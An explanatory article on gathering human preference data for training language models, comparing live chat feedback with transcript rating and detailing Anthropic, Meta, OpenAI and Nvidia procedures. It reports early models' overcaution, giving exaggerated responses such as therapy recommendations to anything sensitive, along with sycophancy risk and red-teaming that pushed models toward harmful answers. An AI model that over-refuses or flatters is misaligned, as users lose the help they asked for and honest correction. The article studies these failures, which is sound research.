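# Live chat evaluation and transcript rating as ways to collect human feedback on language models

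## What live chat feedback and transcript rating are

Live chat feedback and transcript rating are two ways to collect human judgments about a language model's output. Developers use these judgments to train the model further or to find out which of several models people prefer. In live chat feedback, the person talking with the model judges it during the conversation or right after. In transcript rating, other people later judge stored prompts and responses, or whole stored conversations.

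Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their sourdough loaves come out flat and gets two answers. Answer A gives one likely cause, letting the dough rise too long, and explains how to check for it by pressing a finger into the dough. Answer B lists eight possible causes under headings. The user had left the dough overnight in a warm kitchen, so they recognise their mistake in answer A and choose it. A week later, a paid rater reads the question and both answers in a log. The rater doesn't know about the warm kitchen and picks B because it seems more complete.

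Neither was careless. The asker judged which answer helped, and the rater judged which answer would probably help someone who typed that question. The rater can also have the advantage. If the finger test in answer A were wrong, the asker, who asked because they didn't know, could easily miss the error, while the rater would have time to look it up. The asker is a participant, meaning a rater who is talking with the model or has just done so. The paid rater is an observer, who reads a conversation that someone else had.

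### From judgments to training

Each of those two clicks produces a preference pair, which is two responses to the same context with one marked as better. "Better" only means better than the other response in the pair. A pair can be useful for training even if both responses are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

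Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. A reward model takes a context and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a score difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of -log P over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the correction is larger when the rater chose B.

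The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both responses doesn't change the result, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Even many preference pairs can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing that either is good.

The formula also covers disagreement among raters. If a share p of them prefers A, the best-fitting score difference is log(p/(1-p)), which is about 1 when 73 out of 100 prefer A and 0 when they split evenly. The standard formula doesn't account for who the raters were or what they knew. If the two sourdough judgments go into the same dataset with equal weight, they cancel, and the reward model scores the answers equally, even though neither rater thought they were equally good.

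In the next step, fine-tuning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A newer family of methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on raters' choices between pairs of responses.

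### Four choices inside "live" and "asynchronous"

Someone designing a feedback collection has four things to decide, not just whether it is "live" or "asynchronous": who judges, when they judge, what they judge, and how they express their judgment. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) divides evaluation in a similar way, along three independent dimensions: whose perspective a measure reflects (the user's or a third party's), what it targets (the final output or the whole process of working with the model), and its criterion (quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment). These dimensions give eight combinations, of which conventional benchmarks cover one.

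A rater who wasn't the user has to infer what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer the intent behind each prompt, and acknowledged that the raters could get it wrong.

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, also found little agreement between the two kinds of rater. They took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition for chatbots that can talk about anything, choosing twenty at each user rating from 1 to 5. One of them, an experienced dialogue researcher, then rated the logs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13, and grouping the ratings as "low" and "high" raised it only to 0.22. The expert gave a 5 to three conversations, while users had given a 5 to twenty.

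However, this evidence comes from only one expert, and a second user might have disagreed with the first just as much. The chatbots are also long obsolete. Newer evidence suggests that the gap depends on how personal the question is. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, outside human judges agreed with each other on 94% of the original prompts but on only 40% of prompts tailored to a particular user. The 40% is only a rough indication, because the tailored sample was small and the spread was very wide. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible, since the judges had to adopt the point of view of a user whose preferences they might not share.

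Participants can judge during a conversation or at its end, and some collections let them choose when. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where visitors vote between two anonymous models after one or more turns, whenever they have made up their minds.

Strangers usually do the judging when it happens after a conversation, but the original user can do it too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare newly generated answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. They knew why they had asked each question, but they were not in a conversation when they judged. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called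 it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that an observer who disagrees with the asker a third of the time may match the asker's choices as well as the asker would on another day.

Raters can judge one model response within a conversation (a per-turn judgment) or the conversation as a whole (a per-dialogue judgment). *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists different qualities for the two levels, such as relevance to what the user just wrote for a turn, and recovery from errors and depth of topic for a dialogue. An observer who sees one response at the end of a fixed excerpt can't tell whether the model repeats itself or forgets what the user told it earlier. But a single mark for a twenty-turn conversation doesn't show which response earned it. Collecting both kinds of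 judgment costs more and, as Mehri and colleagues warn, can tire raters enough to lower the quality of the data.

Raters can choose between two responses, rank several, give each a score, click a thumb up or down, or write a comment. These formats can only partly be converted into one another. A ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs. Scores can be turned into a ranking, but not the reverse, which is one reason *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had participants place each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider made the task more demanding and the scores harder to compare between people. A thumb up or down usually comes without a second response to compare with, so training on it requires a method that accepts single labelled responses.

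Developers don't always use all the detail they collect. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let participants using Anthropic's interface say how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

The table classifies five collections by the four choices. The conversations that Finch and Choi used have two rows because two kinds of rater judged them.

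| Collection | Who | When | What | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Participant | During | Each turn | Choice between two responses |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Observer | Later | Responses to one stored prompt | Ranking |
| Kirk and colleagues | Participant | During and right after | Each turn, then the whole dialogue | Scores, then attribute ratings and free text |
| Chiang and colleagues | Participant | After one or more turns | The exchange so far | Choice, with "tie" and "both are bad" |
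| Finch and Choi: Alexa Prize users | Participant | Right after | Whole dialogue | Score from 1 to 5 |
| Finch and Choi: expert | Observer | Later | Whole dialogue | Score from 1 to 5 |

Lambert discusses whether the person who writes the prompts should also judge the responses, given the worry that this encourages sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery where the user needed correction. Splitting the two jobs is easy for single questions but close to unworkable in a long conversation, because somebody has to pick a response before the user can write the next message.

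### On-policy data

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, and strictly on-policy data comes from its most recent version. The term is looser with human feedback. Lambert applies it to feedback on outputs from the current family of models, so feedback on a close predecessor's outputs also counts.

Feedback on an old model's outputs is less useful for a new model, for two reasons. First, if the old model often invented references and the new one rarely does, pairs that penalise invented references have little left to correct, and the new model's own faults don't appear in the data. Second, the reward model was trained to score the old model's kind of answer, so its scores for a different kind are extrapolations. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this in pairs where both responses scored high. Their reward model was less accurate on those pairs, partly because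 such good responses were rare in its training data, and they took this as a reason to keep collecting feedback on newer models.

A recent experiment gives a sense of the size of the effect. *CroCo* (2026) reports DPO training of a language model called EuroLLM-9B on response pairs that a different model, aya-3B, had generated. The gains over the starting point reached at most 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative, whereas the same procedure with EuroLLM's own responses came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. (An unrelated model is presumably a harsher test than last month's version of the same one.)

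Old ratings and ratings of other models' outputs are still useful. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) covers three models, each trained in two rounds with every ordering of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Off-policy pairs worked better early in preference training, and on-policy pairs later. A team with many old ratings might sensibly use them first and collect new ones for the later rounds.

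Both live chat and transcript rating can produce on-policy or off-policy feedback. Participants in the PRISM collection talked with 21 different models, so most of that live feedback is off-policy for anyone who trains a model on it. Observers who rate transcripts can judge the current model's new responses to stored prompts, but the earlier turns of a long conversation are harder to refresh because the user was responding to an older model.

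### Training a model or comparing finished ones

A developer can train on a click or count the same click as a vote for one finished model over another. Both uses apply the Bradley-Terry formula, but a reward model gives each response its own score, while Chiang and colleagues fit one score per model and rank the models by it. Bai and colleagues used participants' choices for both purposes and give a conversion between the scales. A one-point lead in reward score corresponds to a lead of about 174 points in Elo, the rating system from chess, and means a 73% chance of winning.

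Errors in human ratings affect model ranking and training differently. A ranking averages many votes, so much of the random error in single votes cancels out. If raters favour long answers, this bias distorts the ranking only to the extent that the models differ in answer length. Training adjusts a model to raise its score, so the same bias can teach it to write long answers whether or not the question needs them.

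Most direct comparisons between participants and observers, including the Alexa Prize test and the work of Lee and colleagues, concern finished models. Even these comparisons are scarce. Of the 20 papers on dialogue systems that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used observers, two used participants, and only one used both. Evidence that participants separate two chatbots more sharply than observers do is useful for deciding how to compare chatbots, but it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on participants' judgments would produce a better chatbot. Testing that would take an experiment that trains reward models on each kind of judgment separately and keeps everything else the same.

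## Collecting feedback in live chat with paid raters

A developer that has no users yet, or wants feedback on an unreleased model, can pay people to chat with the model. Bai and colleagues did this for Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), and they described the procedure in unusual detail, including their mistakes. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes a similar collection of 1.4 million comparisons, compared with about 162,000 in HH-RLHF. The models are obsolete, but anyone planning a live collection still has to decide how to carry out the same steps.

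### Recruiting and testing raters

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their participants without an entrance test. They invited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They then read the conversations of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They also added freelancers from Upwork, another marketplace, after a similarly light check, and the regular group came to around 30 people.

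The researchers conjectured that people who write well and start interesting conversations also judge responses well. They later compared their own judgments with the participants' on about 320 pairs and found only about 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers let participants decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

*Llama 2* describes four tests that Meta gave applicants before they started work. The first was a timed test of grammar, reading and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing. In the third, applicants graded and ranked responses, and passed if they matched Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded the responses by hand.

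A test like Meta's selects people who share the team's criteria, which makes sense if the team wants raters to apply a written safety policy. It makes less sense if the team wants to learn what different people like, because it turns away people whose preferences differ from the team's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes collecting feedback for this second purpose from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They could ask questions about the task during a training phase, but were instructed to rank responses only by their own opinions and values.

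The form of payment also affects the conversations. Mechanical Turk pays by the task and Upwork can pay by the hour. In Anthropic's regular group, the two marketplaces supplied similar numbers of people, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour.

### One session from start to finish

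Participants in Anthropic's data collection first saw a pop-up with basic instructions to chat with the model, ask for help with any text-only task, and choose the more helpful and honest response each time. A longer page gave graded examples, including one where the user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. A response that gives an exact price is terrible, because the model has no access to that information. A response that acknowledges this is good, and one that also gives a rough estimate is better.

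The instructions also asked participants to check facts. Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking, and participants often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Raters paid by the task lose money when they spend time checking links, so a team that wants facts checked probably has to pay for that time.

The participant then writes a message and two responses appear. The software should put them in random order and hide which model wrote which. Otherwise, if one model always appears on the left, a habit of clicking the left-hand response will look like a preference for that model. The software should also record the positions so that researchers can check that participants choose the left-hand response about half the time over thousands of pairs.

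Raters then choose between the two responses. Lambert describes Anthropic's interface as a row of eight buttons, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral button. Raters who found the responses equally good or bad were supposed to click near the middle. Meta's raters chose a response and then labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

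The chosen response stays in the conversation, the other disappears, and the participant writes the next message. A typical Anthropic conversation produced about four comparisons. Late in the project, Upwork participants could also edit a response. If the edit was an improvement, the researchers stored the edited and original versions as the preference pair, in place of the two model responses. Less than 10% of the data from that phase involved such edits. Editing helps when both responses are poor, but the improved text is partly written by a person and is no longer something the model would write.

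At the end of a conversation, raters could write notes in Anthropic's interface and rate the conversation as a whole. They had picked the better of two responses at every turn, so this rating probably overstates how well the model performs in ordinary use, where no one makes that choice.

### Turning six turns into six training examples

Suppose a participant has a six-turn conversation, where a turn is one message and the model's response to it. In the table, w1 is the response the participant chose at turn 1, r1 is the one they rejected, and so on.

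| Example | New message | Context the reward model reads | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My landlord won't fix the damp in my bathroom." | message 1 | w1 | r1 |
| 2 | "OK, write him that letter." | message 1, w1, message 2 | w2 | r2 |
| 3 | "Too angry. Make it friendlier." | the above, w2, message 3 | w3 | r3 |
| 4 | "Say I first reported it in March." | the above, w3, message 4 | w4 | r4 |
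| 5 | "Cut it to 150 words." | the above, w4, message 5 | w5 | r5 |
| 6 | "What should the subject line be?" | the above, w5, message 6 | w6 | r6 |

Developers call this unrolling the conversation. Each row becomes a separate preference pair. Lambert explains that in fine-tuning, developers exclude the earlier turns from the loss, so the model learns only from the last response in each example.

The six pairs contain less information than six pairs from six conversations. The same person made all the choices, so if they like short answers, they may choose the shorter response all six times. The pairs also share text, since w1 is the better response in example 1 and part of the context in the other five. If w1 names the wrong housing law, the mistake is in all six pairs.

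A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If n judgments come in groups of k, and judgments in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (k - 1)ρ)

independent judgments for estimating an average, such as how often people prefer the longer response. Suppose 10,000 conversations of six turns yield 60,000 pairs and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 2, so the pairs are worth about 30,000. Grouping by person can matter much more. If 20 people judge 5,000 pairs each, even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 100,000 pairs to the equivalent of about 2,000. (These correlations are made up for illustration.) A reward model can still learn a great deal from the variety of topics in those 100,000 pairs, but it learns the taste of 20 people.

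All pairs from one conversation should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. If example 3 is in the training set and example 4 is in the test set, the reward model has already been trained on most of the text in the test example, and its measured accuracy will probably be too high. Long conversations also get more weight than short ones, as do the raters who like having them. A team can correct this by giving each pair from a six-turn conversation one sixth of the weight, but it then makes less use of the data it paid for.

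Later contexts also depend on earlier choices. If r1 had advised calling the council's housing inspector and the participant had chosen it, there would have been no letter to soften or shorten, and examples 2 to 6 would have been about inspections. By the sixth message the participant has made five choices between two responses, so the data contains only one of at least 32 paths the conversation could have taken.

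Every earlier response in that path won a comparison, so the path isn't random. When a model is in use, its responses aren't selected this way, and it more often has to continue from a mediocre one. A team that cares about recovery from mistakes could have the software occasionally continue from the rejected response, and tell participants that it does. In Anthropic's data, at least, later turns weren't much harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn and about equally accurate on all the others.

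### What Anthropic's harmlessness data left out

Anthropic ran a separate red-teaming task, in which participants tried to make the model behave badly. At each turn they chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. Bai and colleagues chose this design to let participants explore how far they could push the model, which suited the team's other research.

Suppose a participant asks how to read a partner's private messages. One response is "I can't help with that", and the other explains where the phone stores its backups. The participant chooses the explanation, as instructed. The label is then reversed for training, so the refusal counts as better, and this first pair is useful.

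From the next turn on, the model has already given in, so the participant never gets to reply to the refusal with "But she's lying to me", and no pair compares a good answer to that objection with a poor one. The refusal was curt but still won because the only alternative was harmful. The model therefore learned what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, saw no examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request.

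The effects appeared in fine-tuning, where many of the earlier models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, an approach they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in fine-tuning partly solved the problem. They advised others who want harmless models to have participants mostly choose the better response.

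In early versions of the task, participants had to provoke harmful responses from the model and then pick the least harmful one, and some made mistakes because they found this confusing. One possible fix is for the participant to mark the more harmful response and for the software to continue the conversation from the other one.

Meta's raters also wrote adversarial prompts, but they chose the response they preferred and recorded whether each response was safe. *Llama 2* reports that both responses were safe in 47% of the safety pairs, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and neither was safe in 35%. The pairs with two safe responses can show which way of handling a risky request is better. When both responses were unsafe, raters could only pick the less bad one.

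### Collecting and retraining every week

Anthropic collected its data in three portions, each from a different kind of model.

| Portion | Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A starting model with no training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several candidates, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
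| Online | Models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues call the first two portions the static data. For the online portion, they fine-tuned the best model they could and had participants chat with it. They then added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new language model on the mixture. They repeated this process about once a week for around five weeks. "Online" is slightly misleading, since each round trained a new model instead of continuously updating the same one.

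The purpose was to get judgments on better responses, which were scarce in the static data. The final reward model predicted participants' choices with 74% accuracy on the base portion, 70% on the rejection-sampling portion and 67% on the online portion. The lower accuracy was a good sign, because it meant participants were comparing responses that were harder to tell apart.

Participants preferred models trained with the online data to models trained on the static data alone. But the preferred models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained one model on the 44,000 base pairs and another on the same number of pairs, with about 15,000 from each portion, and kept all other settings the same. Participants clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

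This is good evidence that pairs from improved models are more useful than the same number of pairs from the starting model. But it doesn't separate the effect of the online data from that of the rejection-sampling data, which made up another third of the mixture. The group of participants also changed, and the researchers thought the participants' quality had probably improved during the project, so part of the gain may have come from better judges.

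Weekly retraining with reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. If both responses come from a model that tends to answer in the same way, raters have little to choose between. Anthropic therefore put several versions from different points in training into the interface at once.

Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more raters joined and worked faster. It started raters on simple prompts, moved them to harder ones, and used the newest models for each round. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply from batch to batch, which *Llama 2* attributes to better models giving two good responses. The average example also grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Longer responses probably account for most of this growth. *Llama 2* partly credits an effort to collect more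 multi-turn conversations, but the average conversation had 4.4 turns in the first batch and 4.3 in the last.

Companies that supply human data also tend to deliver it in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract of six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away more of these batches than of later ones. The buyer aims to see the data improving the model by week four or five, which requires having the training pipeline ready before the first batch arrives.

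### What developers have disclosed since

Meta kept much of this procedure for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting new preference data in every cycle, with a similar four-level scale. Meta discarded pairs whose responses were too similar. It trained the reward model on all the data gathered so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the judgments behind a current commercial model came from people in a live conversation. *Llama 2* and HH-RLHF show what worked in 2022 and 2023, but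 leading developers may work differently now.

Some projects still unroll conversations, including some that use no human judgments for their preference pairs. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes turning each stored conversation with n model responses into n training examples, each including the full history up to that point. Two other language models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then generated the responses for each pair. This is cheap, but the users' later messages still reply to the original responses rather than the new ones.

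Even the older documentation is easy to misread. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dropped only the response pairs with the weakest level of preference, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their data, infers that Anthropic kept only pairs in which one response was considerably better. Anyone publishing a dataset can prevent such mistakes by stating how many pairs each filter removed.

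### Design choices

**Free or assigned topics.** Free conversation gives variety, and participants know what they want from it, but the quality of their ratings is hard to check. Teams usually check quality by giving several raters the same items and comparing their answers with each other or with answers the team has agreed on. Bai and colleagues couldn't easily do this, because no two participants had the same conversation. Assigned prompts make the comparison possible and fill gaps in coverage, but a participant assigned a question about a damp bathroom may not have one, and then has to imagine what would help. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 3,603 participants judged responses to set prompts before writing their own. That order seems sensible, because the team can also use the shared prompts to see who has understood the task.

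The two responses a rater compares can come from one model or from two. Comparing responses from the same model shows which of its behaviors to strengthen. With two models, the responses differ more, and each choice also counts as a vote for one of the models. Meta used two versions of its model for each pair and varied the randomness of the sampling. In a longer conversation, the history soon contains responses from both models, and each has to continue from text the other wrote. The votes therefore show which model writes the better next response, but not which would hold the better conversation alone.

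**Ties and strength of preference.** Forcing raters to choose gives a label for every pair, but some of those labels carry little information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the raters' choice in 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better / unsure". Anthropic and the Llama 3 team at Meta both made raters choose and then discarded the closest pairs, which has much the same effect as allowing ties and discarding them.

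Ties can be useful in training because counting a tie as half a vote for each response teaches the reward model to score them equally. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, argues for studying ties because people sometimes have no preference, and warns that pairwise choices tend to favour assertive responses. But a tired participant may click "tie" just to get on with the conversation.

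Strength labels can also go directly into the loss. Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores:

loss = -log σ(r_w - r_l - m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x))

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and m is 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 and 1/3 for the next two labels, and 0 for the weakest. If the chosen response already scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. *Llama 2* reports that adding the margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%. Margins up to three times as large helped a little more on the clearest pairs but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest ones.

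That is a small gain for an extra click at every turn. Strength labels are more useful for showing which pairs to leave out and when raters can no longer tell the responses apart. Each label also needs a record of who gave it, because one rater may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better". *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from strength of preference, groups judgments by rater, which requires many judgments from each person. A small regular group like Anthropic's can easily supply these.

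In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared long stored reports and had to write a short reason for each choice. The researchers used the reasons only to check quality. Such reasons can help reviewers spot raters who misread the task or always reward length. Writing a sentence adds little to the time it takes to read two full reports, but in a live chat it interrupts the participant before every new message. Asking for a reason in about one turn in ten, chosen at random, would still let reviewers check raters' reasoning without interrupting most of the conversation.

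**Response delay.** Picking the best of 16 candidates takes longer than generating one response. Anthropic's participants pointed out that these models were slower, and the researchers raised the pay per task to compensate. Lambert observes that since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, people may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. If one response arrives seconds before the other, a participant may also learn to recognise the model behind it. The simplest remedy is to show both responses together once they are complete.

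### Signs of a failing collection

A team can find evidence of most of the common failures in its logs if it records the rater, the time, the position of each response and the exact model version.

| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Participants rush | Very short first messages and choices made too fast to have read both responses | Read the conversations, then change how the pay works |
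| Participants reuse conversations | Many nearly identical openings from one person | Suggest new kinds of task and limit repeats |
| Participants steer to easy topics | Agreement rises while the range of topics shrinks | Assign some harder prompts, and don't pay for agreement |
| The interface serves an old model | Version numbers in the log lag behind training | Stop the batch and update the model |
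| Position drives the choice | One side wins clearly more than half the time | Check that the order is random, then check each rater |

A short message isn't necessarily a poor one. "Cut it to 150 words" is a good fifth message, for example, so the comparison should use only first messages. Discouraging repetition too strongly can also make conversations less typical of ordinary use. Bai and colleagues suspected that participants who had done the task many times drifted towards esoteric conversations, which ordinary users rarely have.

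A team's own incentives can push participants toward easy topics. When Anthropic had participants review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to judge. A bonus for agreement would have rewarded them for choosing simpler subjects. The researchers then tried scoring participants on how well they reviewed others, but these scores matched poorly with the researchers' own judgments of who wrote good conversations. In the end, they relied on spot checks.

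An outdated model in the interface is easy to miss because the conversations look normal. Besides the version numbers, a team can check the reward model's accuracy. At Anthropic, this accuracy fell as the responses improved, so if it is exactly the same on a supposedly new batch as on the last one, the new batch may have come from the old model. Deadlines add to the problem. Lambert notes that in the last weeks of a contract, a team whose training has fallen behind may have to keep collecting judgments on models it doesn't trust.

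A rise in near-ties may mean that the models have improved, as it did at Meta, but tired raters or two copies of the same model would also produce one. To check whether the raters are the cause, the team can add some clear-cut pairs from an old batch to the new one. If raters still clearly prefer one response in those pairs, the rise comes from the models.

Some errors only become apparent when someone rereads the data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each pair in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data hurt a reward model's accuracy on a small set of trusted examples, chosen to reveal a bias towards long or flattering responses. Human annotators examined 100 of the flagged pairs and found 47 mislabelled. The method was designed to find bad pairs, so this isn't the error rate of the whole dataset, but it does suggest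 that when there is only time to reread some of the data, rereading flagged pairs will uncover more errors than rereading random ones.

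## Collecting ratings and rankings of stored transcripts

In a live chat, only the person in the conversation judges each response. With stored transcripts, a team can show the same two responses to five people, see where they disagree, and ask for more judgments where it needs them. However, these raters have to guess what the user wanted.

### Preparing a batch

Collecting ratings starts with a sample of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. They removed prompts that shared a long opening, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. No user had prompts in both the training data and the test data.

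A purely random sample may contain too few rare or difficult requests. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from Nvidia. Before sampling, they grouped general and scientific prompts by topic and complexity, and programming and multilingual prompts by language.

Models then generate the candidate responses. For each HelpSteer3 prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote one response. A developer that needs on-policy data would use its current model, perhaps alongside others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) mixed summaries of Reddit posts written by their current model, their starting model and the people who had written the posts.

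The longer stored conversations in HelpSteer3 contained ChatGPT's responses, which Nvidia didn't want to use, so other models wrote new responses for the earlier turns. Raters saw only the new version and judged only the last response. As in EngGPT2, the user had written the later messages in reply to the original responses, not the new ones.

The software should hide model names and shuffle the responses, as in a live collection. The team can also search stored responses for giveaways, such as a model naming its developer. Nvidia's previous dataset shows why shuffling matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The paper suggests that stronger models may have appeared second more often, or that raters favoured the response they read last. Strictly random positions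 would have made the first explanation unlikely.

### Assigning raters and settling disputes

For HelpSteer3, three to five people independently judged each comparison, and each gave a reason in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scientific prompts went to people with relevant degrees, and programming prompts went to people who had worked as software engineers. They could search the web but not use a language model. Teams have to book such specialists early because, according to Lambert, vendors schedule mathematics and coding work weeks ahead.

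Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgment per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. But they drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. When three people judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If the three had made independent errors, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tend to misjudge the same pairs, which limits the benefit of adding raters.

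In HelpSteer3, raters compared two responses on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. When raters disagreed, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments and rounded their average, so ratings of 1, 2, 2 and -3 would become 2. They discarded the comparison if those three judgments spanned more than two points. For example, they would discard ratings of -3, -1, 2 and 3 because the closest three span four points. Comparisons whose average rounded to zero stayed in the public data but were not used to train reward models. The team also removed a comparison if even one rater marked both responses as invalid.

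Discarding disputed data may not help. When Stiennon and colleagues filtered theirs, the reward model generally became less accurate. Judgments that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Their raters judged short summaries, so the result may not hold for long technical answers. A team can test this on its own data by training one reward model on all of it and another on the filtered subset.

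The delivered file should contain every individual judgment, with the rater, time and reason, as well as the final label, because a buyer who receives only final labels can't later try a different rule for turning judgments into labels. Lambert warns that the default contract terms often forbid releasing the data openly, so anyone who plans to publish it should read the contract closely.

### Working with the raters

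Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem from an earlier summarisation project, in which raters liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. They compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. New raters were paid to practise, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls.

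Before seeing the original post, raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew what the summary was meant to say.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The two rates are the same within the margins of error, so the remaining disagreement probably came more from the difficulty of the comparisons than from poor rater training. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

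Close contact between annotators and researchers may also have drawbacks. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups of annotators for about a year. One group worked inside IBM and talked directly with the researchers, while the other worked for an outside company and communicated through an intermediary. The inside group produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. Both groups wrote and reviewed conversations rather than ranking responses. The inside group was also paid by the hour while the outside group had incentives per task, so the difference may be due as much to pay as to communication.

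Ouyang and colleagues selected their raters with a test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers', with a cutoff of roughly 75%. The selected raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test therefore didn't obviously improve agreement, although it also measured how well people recognised sensitive content, which agreement on rankings doesn't capture.

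### How InstructGPT turned rankings into training data

Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine responses to a prompt. The rater scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses, with ties for those of similar quality.

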